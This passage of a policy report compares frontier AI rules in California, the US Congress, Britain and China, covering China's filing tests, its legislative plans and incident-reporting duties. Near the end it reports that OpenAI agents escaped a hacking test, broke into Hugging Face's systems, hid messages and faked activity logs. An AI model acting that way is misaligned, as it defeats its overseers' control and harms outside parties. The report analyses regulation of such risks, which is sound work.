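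Smith gives some evidence that regulation has drawbacks, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law when those delays happened, so other causes, such as data protection law, must explain them. The EU has a general AI law. Even if it caused the whole difference between the UK and EU figures, which is doubtful, it would account for only four more delayed or withheld releases in every hundred.

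A delay can still do harm when the model is useful for defense. In October AI tools found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used in 70 percent of websites. Governments and companies around the world shut down sites while they protected themselves. The British government is using frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, and two pilots have helped to fix more than 1,000. If a new model reached British defenders two months after foreign attackers had it, safety testing could leave the country more exposed. That is a strong argument for a short deadline on pre-release tests, or for giving defenders early access. The argument doesn't apply to incident reports or published safety plans, which needn't delay a release.

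Waiting for the United States also makes less sense than it did in 2025. Congress still hasn't acted, but California and New York have, so the main developers already prepare the documents that Britain would require. Burnham seems to accept the need for such requirements, since he told MPs that developers should disclose risks, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. But he proposed these duties for an international agreement, not a British bill.

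### How much leverage does Britain have?

The claim that Britain can't do much about foreign developers is partly true. Smith argues that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. British inspectors can't inspect a data center in Texas. If a company withdrew its best model to avoid a British rule, British businesses and the government's cyber defenders would suffer. Narayan similarly said that the spread of open models makes it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

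But British regulators have already changed what foreign developers do. In November the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced that ten developers had made or promised improvements after it scrutinized them. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ICO had questioned whether they could justify training on personal data and whether they explained this use clearly. It is now monitoring whether they keep their promises.

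The ICO has two advantages over AISI. Data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain, and the ICO can fine those that break it. Parliament could give a frontier AI law the same reach. The comparison has limits, because some of the ten have only promised to change, and rewriting a privacy policy costs a company much less than postponing a major release, so a developer would agree to it more readily.

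Britain could therefore probably impose reporting and transparency duties without losing access to models. Developers already send incident reports to California, and sending the UK government a copy would take little extra work. A right to test models before release would be harder to enforce, particularly if the US government objected again, and the UK would have to be willing to block untested models from its market. A power to stop training abroad would be almost useless unless the company had staff or assets in Britain that a court could reach.

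Google DeepMind is an exception because its headquarters are in London, though its parent company is American. British law can protect its employees when they report dangers, and a British court can order its managers to produce documents. Ministers also have easy access to its leaders. Burnham spoke to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chairman, about the pace of AI development two days before facing the committee. Google could respond to heavy rules by moving sensitive work elsewhere, but moving hundreds of researchers would be harder than delaying a product.

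## What must a Chinese developer do before releasing a model?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China must test it, send the results to its provincial internet regulator and wait for a filing number. The tests mainly check the model's output, especially on politics, and they don't apply to a model a company uses only in-house. California and Britain don't make developers wait for official clearance before a release.

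### The rules in force

China has regulated AI one kind of service at a time, so a single chatbot can fall under all of these rules:

| Rule | In force | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank or generate content | File the algorithm if the service could sway public opinion; let users turn off personalization |
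| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, and their technology suppliers | File the algorithm on the same condition; verify users' identities; label altered content |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; stop prohibited content; assess and file the service if it could sway public opinion |
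| Labeling measures | September 2025 | Services that generate content and platforms that spread it | Add a visible or audible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Anyone who runs a network in China | Protect systems and data; stop prohibited content |
| Human-like interaction measures | July 2026 | AI companions and similar services | Protect minors and vulnerable users; limit emotional dependence |

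The filing duty applies to services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) translates the phrase. The wording comes from older rules on forums, chat rooms and live streams. Regulators read it broadly, so a company that opens a general chatbot to the public should expect to file.

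A developer that only supplies a model to other companies may also have to file its algorithms. The deep synthesis provisions require this of technology suppliers that meet the same condition, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by the law firm Han Kun.

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding a clause on AI safety and development, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It gives developers no specific new duty, so the law's older security and content duties and the amendment's higher fines matter more to them.

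The newest measures, on human-like services, respond to worries about people becoming attached to chatbots. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to bring in a human when a user threatened suicide.

### From self-test to filing number

The Interim Measures, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English, require a security assessment and a filing but don't set out each step. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has developed the procedure in practice:

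1. **Self-assessment.** The company tests its training data, its model and its safeguards against the national standard, or hires someone to do it, and writes a report.
2. **Submission.** It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office with its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. **Testing.** The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service, usually through a test account. It can send the company back to fix problems.
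4. **Filing.** The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it and issues a number.
5. **Launch.** The company displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place.

A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can follow a shorter process, called registration, with the local office.

The average filing time in Beijing fell to two months after the city started giving applicants individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The National Security Agency could hold a model for about as long under the American Gottheimer–Lawler bill, but the Chinese procedure has no rule that lets a company launch if officials take too long.

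By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures don't show how many models or AI companies China has, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) pointed out, because one company can file several services.

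The rules are less clear about updates. The national standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important". A company must also update its filing when the details in it change. Apple completed a filing in November to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But the CAC's notice records only one changed filing in September and October. Chinese developers release new versions far more often than that, so they probably handle most updates internally or file new versions as separate services.

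### A worked example

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the full text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is only recommended, but according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that source. It must check again after collecting the data, then filter everything that remains.

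Suppose a company has trained a text chatbot on 10 million documents. The table shows the smallest samples the standard allows, the pass marks, and some invented results:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 documents | At least 96% clean (no more than 160 bad) | 120 bad: pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 1 million documents (10%) | At least 98% clean (no more than 20,000 bad) | 15,000 bad: pass |
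| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% safe (no more than 100 bad) | 70 bad: pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% safe (no more than 100 bad) | 85 bad: pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% (285) | Refuses 282: **fail** |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% (15) | Refuses 9: pass |

The chatbot fails because it has to pass every test, and it refused three fewer questions than it needed to. The company could train it to refuse more often, but it might then refuse harmless questions and fail the last test instead.

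The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and the test covers the model's raw output, before the filters that users would encounter. A model that just meets the 90 percent pass mark for answers should therefore give bad answers less often than one time in ten when used in a public chatbot.

The company writes its own test questions, and 300 questions is a small sample. A model that would refuse only 93 percent of such questions in the long run has about a one in ten chance of passing, and the standard sets no limit on retests. Both weaknesses make the CAC's own testing important.

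### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, mainly matter for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

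The company must have at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers, including at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each other risk. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week.

The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. The model has to discuss these subjects without saying anything the authorities prohibit, which is harder than refusing.

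Other requirements protect users. If a service is suitable for children, guardians must be able to limit how long children use it. Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu. Companies must get people's consent before training on their personal data, unless the law allows it on another ground.

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company could include questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but the standard doesn't require it. The scoring would also hide a serious weakness in one area. If 50 of the 2,000 questions dealt with terrorism and the model got all of them wrong, it could still pass, because the standard allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. The refusal test might not catch the problem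 either. If a bank of 500 questions had the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and a model can still pass after answering 15 questions it should have refused.

The standard does cover some technical dangers. Companies must look for backdoors in their models, audit the security of their code and watch for users who try to manipulate the models or steal data. These checks would help against sabotage and hacking, but they don't measure what a model could help a criminal do.

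### What falls outside

The Interim Measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a very capable model, use it to write code or run experiments, and sell access only abroad without filing it under the Measures. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, ordinary cybersecurity and criminal law could apply, but the laboratory would not have had to file the model before the test.

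The Measures also have no computing threshold. A small company with a modest public chatbot has to file it, while a much larger model used only inside a laboratory may not need filing. That makes sense if the main worry is what millions of people read. For catastrophic risk, it would be better to start with the most capable models, including those used only internally.

Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, and it isn't clear that they must file before doing so, because the Interim Measures regulate services. If someone in China builds a public chatbot on those weights, they become the provider and must file or register it. The weights don't include the keyword filters and monitoring staff that the standard requires, and anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing requests.

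Since 16 October 2026 the developer may also have to register with the Ministry of Commerce before publishing weights. The ministry has proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, and exporters must register them while it decides. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

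- at least 10^26 training operations, the same number as in California
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the model was trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

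As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training, and the highest estimate was about a fifth of that. Four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. The parameter test therefore matters more for now, although a developer could avoid it by making a model slightly smaller.

These controls don't amount to a safety review of open models. They don't cover technology that is already public. New open-source releases would get automatic licenses, so a company could export them once it had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry's registration form covers the recipient, the technology and its intended use, ChinaTalk reported, and safety test results are not among the items listed. Foreigners could still use a restricted model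 through a website or an API, which lets their software call the model on the company's servers.

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the procedure within a week. The interim rules require only registration, although The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described it as approval. MiniMax said it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Beijing seems to want to know which models are leaving the country, and to be able to stop them later, without losing the foreign users that open models attract.

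### Penalties and enforcement

Where no other law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures let regulators issue a warning, order the company to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to stop prohibited content can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases. The maximum fine for violating personal data law is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. For a large developer, losing access to the Chinese public would usually cost far more than the content fine.

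The CAC enforces the rules mostly through campaigns. In the first phase of a campaign it reported in July 2026, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Merits & Tree also reported that regulators cracked down in February on false information spread without AI labels. The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and apps that companies had filed or registered by the end of October. Many may have been tiny apps, but plenty of AI products probably reach the public without going through the procedure.

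Some services break the rules even after filing. On 6 December the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau described this year's police inspections of services that had filed or registered. More than 60 percent of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labeled or used training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Over 200 services had not met the basic cybersecurity grading rules. Some leading developers had left the vetting and training of data labelers entirely to contractors, although the national standard requires assessments and regular retraining. Many companies that built apps on a filed model wrongly believed its filing covered them too.

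These results may exaggerate the problem if the police chose companies they already suspected. Still, they support CSET's doubt about how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while its AI companies compete fiercely. The newspaper's account mentions no fines.

### Strict license or content check?

Chinese officials can test a generative AI service and keep it from the public until they are satisfied, so The Straits Times fairly describes the filing requirement as a licensing regime. The police bureau itself calls this filing an entry procedure. In Chinese law, a filing normally puts something on record without granting permission, and the algorithm provisions even allow a company to file within ten working days after its service starts.

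Judging by the number of filings, the procedure has not kept many products off the market. Companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The CAC doesn't publish how many applicants it rejected or how many gave up, so it is unclear from these figures how strict its tests are.

Critics who say the system does little about catastrophic risk have the better argument about frontier models. The tests don't require a company to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and they come too late to prevent accidents during development. Defenders can point to the terrorism category and the security checks, and the CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new system. Official frameworks already discuss loss of control, but a company can get its filing number without testing for it.

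Companies prepare for the tests they have to pass. The police bureau found that most operators still focused their safeguards on making models "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over what happened to the models' outputs and data.

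## Will China pass a general AI law, and does it regulate catastrophic risk?

China will probably not pass a general AI law soon. Officials promised throughout 2026 to speed up work on one, but the legislature had not begun to consider a bill by early December. Official guidance discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but no binding rule specifically requires developers to test their models for these risks.

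### On and off the list

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) publish annual plans for the laws they intend to work on. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 plans listed a draft AI law as a preparatory item, meaning that officials should work on it but needn't submit it that year. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) described the 2024 entry as a promise to submit the draft within the year, but the State Council didn't submit it.

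The 2025 plan replaced the draft law with a pledge to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. That wording could mean one general law or several narrow ones. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has led one of the academic drafts, denied that the change was a retreat. She pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law and the revised Company Law had also disappeared from some annual plans before the legislature passed them. Her examples show that a law can still pass after being left out of a plan, but they don't establish that the AI law will.

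The State Council used stronger language in its 2026 plan, saying the government will accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). But the AI law is not among the 14 drafts that the plan schedules for submission to the Standing Committee.

The NPC Standing Committee's own plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), is even less encouraging. It lists 15 bills already under consideration and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. "Healthy development of AI" appears only among the preparatory projects, with no law named. The relevant bodies are to research and draft these projects promptly, and the committee will consider them as circumstances allow. The 2025 plan used almost the same words.

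### What officials said in 2026

In March the Standing Committee promised to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and needed to balance regulating AI with supporting it. NPC deputies have repeatedly proposed an AI law, but Changhao Wei found no meaningful news about it in the latest committee reports (*Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

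The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, sounded more eager. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for "the AI law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another NDRC official, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Wang also promised separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

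None of these statements gave a date for a bill. Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ended its session by adopting laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but that does not replace a domestic AI law.

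The Standing Committee can pass laws quickly. It first considered the corruption bill at a session that opened on 25 August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and passed it 73 days later, at its next session. So progress on an AI law is probably slow mainly because officials haven't agreed on what it should say, or don't yet think they need one, rather than because of procedure.

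### What the scholars propose

Academics have drafted several complete AI laws, but the government hasn't adopted any of them as its own proposal, and companies aren't legally required to follow them.

A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023 and the second in April 2024. The Model Law centers on a *negative list* of AI products and services that could do serious harm. A company would need a license to develop or provide anything on the list, but would only have to register for everything else. Akin Gump notes that this split is meant to spare most of the industry an excessive compliance burden. The Model Law also places special duties on developers of foundation models, including having a system for managing safety risks.

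Zhang and colleagues published their draft in March 2024. It creates a category called *critical AI* instead of a licensing list. The category covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's rights, and foundation models above thresholds set by regulators for computing power, parameters or use. Developers of critical AI would have stricter safety duties, including regular risk assessments.

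Suppose a Chinese laboratory is training a model that might help someone design a pathogen, and plans to use it only for its own research. The current rules don't require it to file the model. The CASS draft would require a license before the laboratory could continue if the negative list covered such models. Zhang's draft would impose its stricter duties if the model was large enough. Either draft could close the biggest gap in China's current system, but only if officials wrote the list or set the size thresholds to cover such models.

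In October 2026 four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published a newer expert draft that seems to focus on other issues. It covers unauthorized training on artists' work, liability for a chatbot's mistakes and evidence in deepfake cases. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), that it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many pre-launch procedures. A license for powerful models would add another such procedure. A general AI law could therefore pass without doing much about catastrophic risk.

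In 2025, Quan Heng and other NPC deputies proposed sorting AI uses into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk groups, much as the EU's AI Act does. Geopolitechs would be "genuinely surprised" if China adopted such a comprehensive system, given China's rivalry with the United States.

### Where catastrophic risk appears

China's most detailed official treatment of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity center and other bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It warns that AI could give extremists knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and make cyberattacks easier. It also considers whether AI could gain resources and copy itself without permission, and eventually compete with humans for control.

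The framework pairs these risks with countermeasures. For example, developers should keep sensitive data about weapons out of their training sets, and people should keep the final say over important decisions. It proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. Unlike the filing tests, this would treat a highly capable model as riskier than a simple one used for the same purpose. But the framework sets no pass marks or penalties.

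The Party's leaders have endorsed the general aim of regulating AI risks. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a regulatory system for AI safety, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Such statements matter a great deal to the officials who write rules, but they contain no specific testing requirements for companies.

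| Document | What it contributes | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology ethics review measures (December 2023) | Ethics committees review sensitive research; outside experts also review some highly autonomous systems | Binding, but no specific test for catastrophic risk |
| Technical document on generative AI safety (February 2024) | Asks providers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons | Advisory |
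| Central Committee decision (July 2024) | Calls for an AI safety regulatory system | Political direction to officials |
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo (April 2025) | Ask for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Political direction to officials |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Describes weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks and suggests countermeasures | Advisory |
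| National standard GB/T 45654 (November 2025) | Tests content and safeguards; names none of these dangers among its 31 risks | Recommended, but supports filing |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Commits the state to stronger AI risk monitoring | Binding, but no specific new duty for developers |

The ethics measures come closest to a binding check on work inside a laboratory. They apply to companies as well as universities and cover research before a product exists. However, a company's own committee usually does the review, and the measures do not limit how capable a model may be.

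The 2024 technical document on generative AI mentioned self-replication and weapons only in passing and set no tests for them. The national standard based on it didn't add any tests for them either.

Wang's promise of life-cycle safety standards could change this, because such standards would have to cover training and internal use. But the dangers Wang discussed at the same briefing were job losses, discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence, according to IThome's *强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警* (2026). In July Wang had also said that AI should stay under human control, but the specific risks Wang named then were data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026). As of early December 2026, no mandatory Chinese standard on loss of control, or on biological or cyber misuse of frontier models, has been confirmed.

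### Promises and published tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and be more open about their systems' limits.

These promises resemble those that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only mainland Chinese company among them. The Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The alliance's commitments don't require such thresholds, so it's hard to say what would count as breaking them.

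In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, a *yellow line* gives early warning and a *red line* marks an intolerable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with ordinary precautions. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and special authorization. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment or development.

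The laboratory tested this on a range of Chinese and foreign models and published the results in the same month. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks too. The tested models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that Chinese companies released in 2026.

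The exercise showed that a Chinese institution can run such tests and publish them, but Chinese developers have mostly not done so. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The two Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, did not. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in September 2025, but these mainly covered harmful answers and attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

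This evidence is also old, and it covers only what companies publish. A company might test its models privately and share the results with officials. Caixin reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a separate large-model safety department to control the risks of AI agents. Still, outsiders can't check private tests, and China doesn't require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments, as SB 53 does.

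### Narrow rules or later standards?

On one reading of this record, China prefers quick, narrow rules and will keep putting off a general law. In May 2026 Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, praised "small, fast, agile" lawmaking while also promising faster study of a comprehensive AI law, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). Recent practice fits that description. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, on the stated premise that China had no dedicated AI law, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026). Each step solves a practical problem and makes a general law a little less urgent.

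Economic policy also favors delaying a general AI law. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft plan emphasized safe and orderly development, but also made the spread of AI a top national priority and aimed to integrate it into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. A strict law that slowed companies down would make that target harder to reach.

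Chinese officials and scholars often describe the narrow rules as preparation for a general law. In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), CASS legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that court cases and local laws would provide experience for a unified law "when conditions are ripe". Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) likewise presented local AI laws as a trial run for future national safety rules. This approach is sensible for a fast-changing technology, but Zhi's conditions include understanding how AI develops and how industry uses it. Because those will keep changing, officials could say for another decade that the time isn't ripe.

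The other reading is that duties for frontier developers will arrive through technical standards that the government later makes mandatory. This could happen without a new law, because China's Standardization Law already allows mandatory standards to protect health, safety and national security, and forbids companies to provide services that don't meet them. A precedent in AI is the mandatory standard on how to label AI-generated content, which took effect alongside the labeling measures in September 2025.

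Even a recommended standard could have much the same effect if the CAC used it to decide filings. For example, the CAC could add 200 questions on biological weapons to the filing tests, score them separately, and require a model to refuse 95 percent of them. A model that answered 11 of them would then fail, however well it did on the political questions.

That route has a serious limit, because a standard for services applies to a model only when a company offers it to somebody. To cover training and internal use, the government would probably need new measures aimed at developers, or a licensing list like the one the CASS draft proposes. Zhi suggests improving filing, transparency and safety assessment over the next three to five years and, at a suitable time, moving them from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. That would strengthen the system but wouldn't necessarily extend it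 to training or internal use.

There are some signs that people who worry about frontier risks have the leadership's attention. In February 2026 Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, briefed a session on AI at which Premier Li Qiang called for better laws, standards and ethical guidelines, according to the government website gov.cn. But Zhou's laboratory also builds models, and that account doesn't say that he discussed catastrophic risk.

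The evidence so far favors the first reading much more strongly, because it explains four years of legislative plans, while the second depends on a step the government hasn't taken. But both could be right, as officials could postpone the general law and still tighten the standards. If China imposes frontier duties in the next two years, it will most likely do so through standards, because the CAC and the standards bodies can write them without waiting for the legislature. A serious accident involving a Chinese model would make such duties more likely.

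The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2027 will be an early sign of whether a general AI law is coming. The committee's leaders approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, but the public didn't see it until May. If the 2027 plan again lists AI as a preparatory project without naming a bill, further delay will look more likely. If it schedules a first reading of an AI law, or officials publish a draft for comment, a general law could follow within months.

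The best evidence that China is moving to regulate catastrophic risk would be a draft standard that sets pass marks for tests of biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with a CAC rule that companies include the results in their filings. The prefix GB would mark the standard as mandatory, and GB/T as recommended. The evidence would be stronger still if regulators punished a company for skipping the tests, or required them before a laboratory used a model internally. New standards that covered only content, labels and privacy would suggest that Beijing still treats catastrophic risk as a matter for guidance.

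## Where do the four sets of rules agree, and where do they differ?

The two American texts share most of their definitions, while the British and Chinese rules use almost none of them. Only California's SB 53 and China's measures are in force, and they deal mainly with different dangers.

### The four side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The federal column follows the July bill, not Trahan's unpublished rewrite.

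| | California (SB 53) | US Congress (H.R. 9925) | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force since January 2026 | In committee; lapses 3 January 2027 | No frontier AI law; cyber bill nearly through Parliament | Measures in force since August 2023; no general AI law |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties by revenue and AI spending | Running an essential or digital service, or supplying one as a designated critical supplier | Offering generative AI to the public; filing if it could sway opinion |
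| Harms targeted | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same, with cyber weapons added | Disruption of essential services | Mainly prohibited content; also discrimination, privacy and commercial harm |
| Duties before release | Transparency report; framework for large developers | Same, with federal minimum standards for frameworks | None for a model | Test, file and wait for a number |
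| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 24 hours, for regulated services only | No rule for model incidents; general cybersecurity rules apply |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual audit for large developers; licensed IVO for very large ones | AISI tests, if the developer agrees | Review by the internet regulator |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | None | Regulator can refuse a filing or suspend a public service |
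| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (bill as introduced) | 10 million yuan for content; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for personal data |

California has a law in force that targets catastrophes, but nobody can use it to stop a model. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot from the public, but they mostly test its content. H.R. 9925 would target catastrophes and also create a power to stop models. Its column is the only one of the four without a law in force or a bill close to passing.

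The most serious dangers don't carry the highest fines. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue breaks one rule and takes 30 days to fix the violation. California could fine it $1 million, and the federal bill would allow $30 million. The British bill would allow $800 million, but only if the developer also ran a regulated service, such as a data center, and broke the rules for that service. China could fine it about $1.4 million over prohibited content and $1 billion over personal data.

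The reporting deadlines differ less than they seem to, because different companies file the reports. The American texts require the company that built the model to report, while the British bill requires this of the company whose service failed, which may know very little about the model.

### The Hugging Face breach under each text

In July 2026, OpenAI models, including at least one unreleased model, got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Some of the agents also hid messages and faked activity logs. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, according to Broadband Breakfast. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

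Both American texts apply only if the models took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is likely for OpenAI's newest systems but unconfirmed. The table is written as if H.R. 9925 had been law in July and its reporting system had been running. The entries for Britain and China cover the same breach as if both companies had been in that country, and those for Britain also treat the cyber bill and its October AI clause as having been in force.

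| | Did the developer have to report it? | To whom, and by when | Does loss of control count without an injury? | Are internal tests covered? | Could anyone order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services, by 5 August, if it had qualified | No | Yes | No |
| H.R. 9925 | Almost certainly | Under Secretary of Commerce, by 24 July | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
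| UK bill | No | The hacked company's regulator, within 24 hours, if that company were a regulated service | Only through its effect on a service | Not as such | No |
| China's AI rules | No | Nobody | No such category | No | No |

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because nobody was injured. If the attack had shut down a clinic's computers and hurt one patient, OpenAI would have had to report it by 5 August. This would have been true even though the attack happened during a test, because SB 53's exclusion for tests applies only to its deception category.

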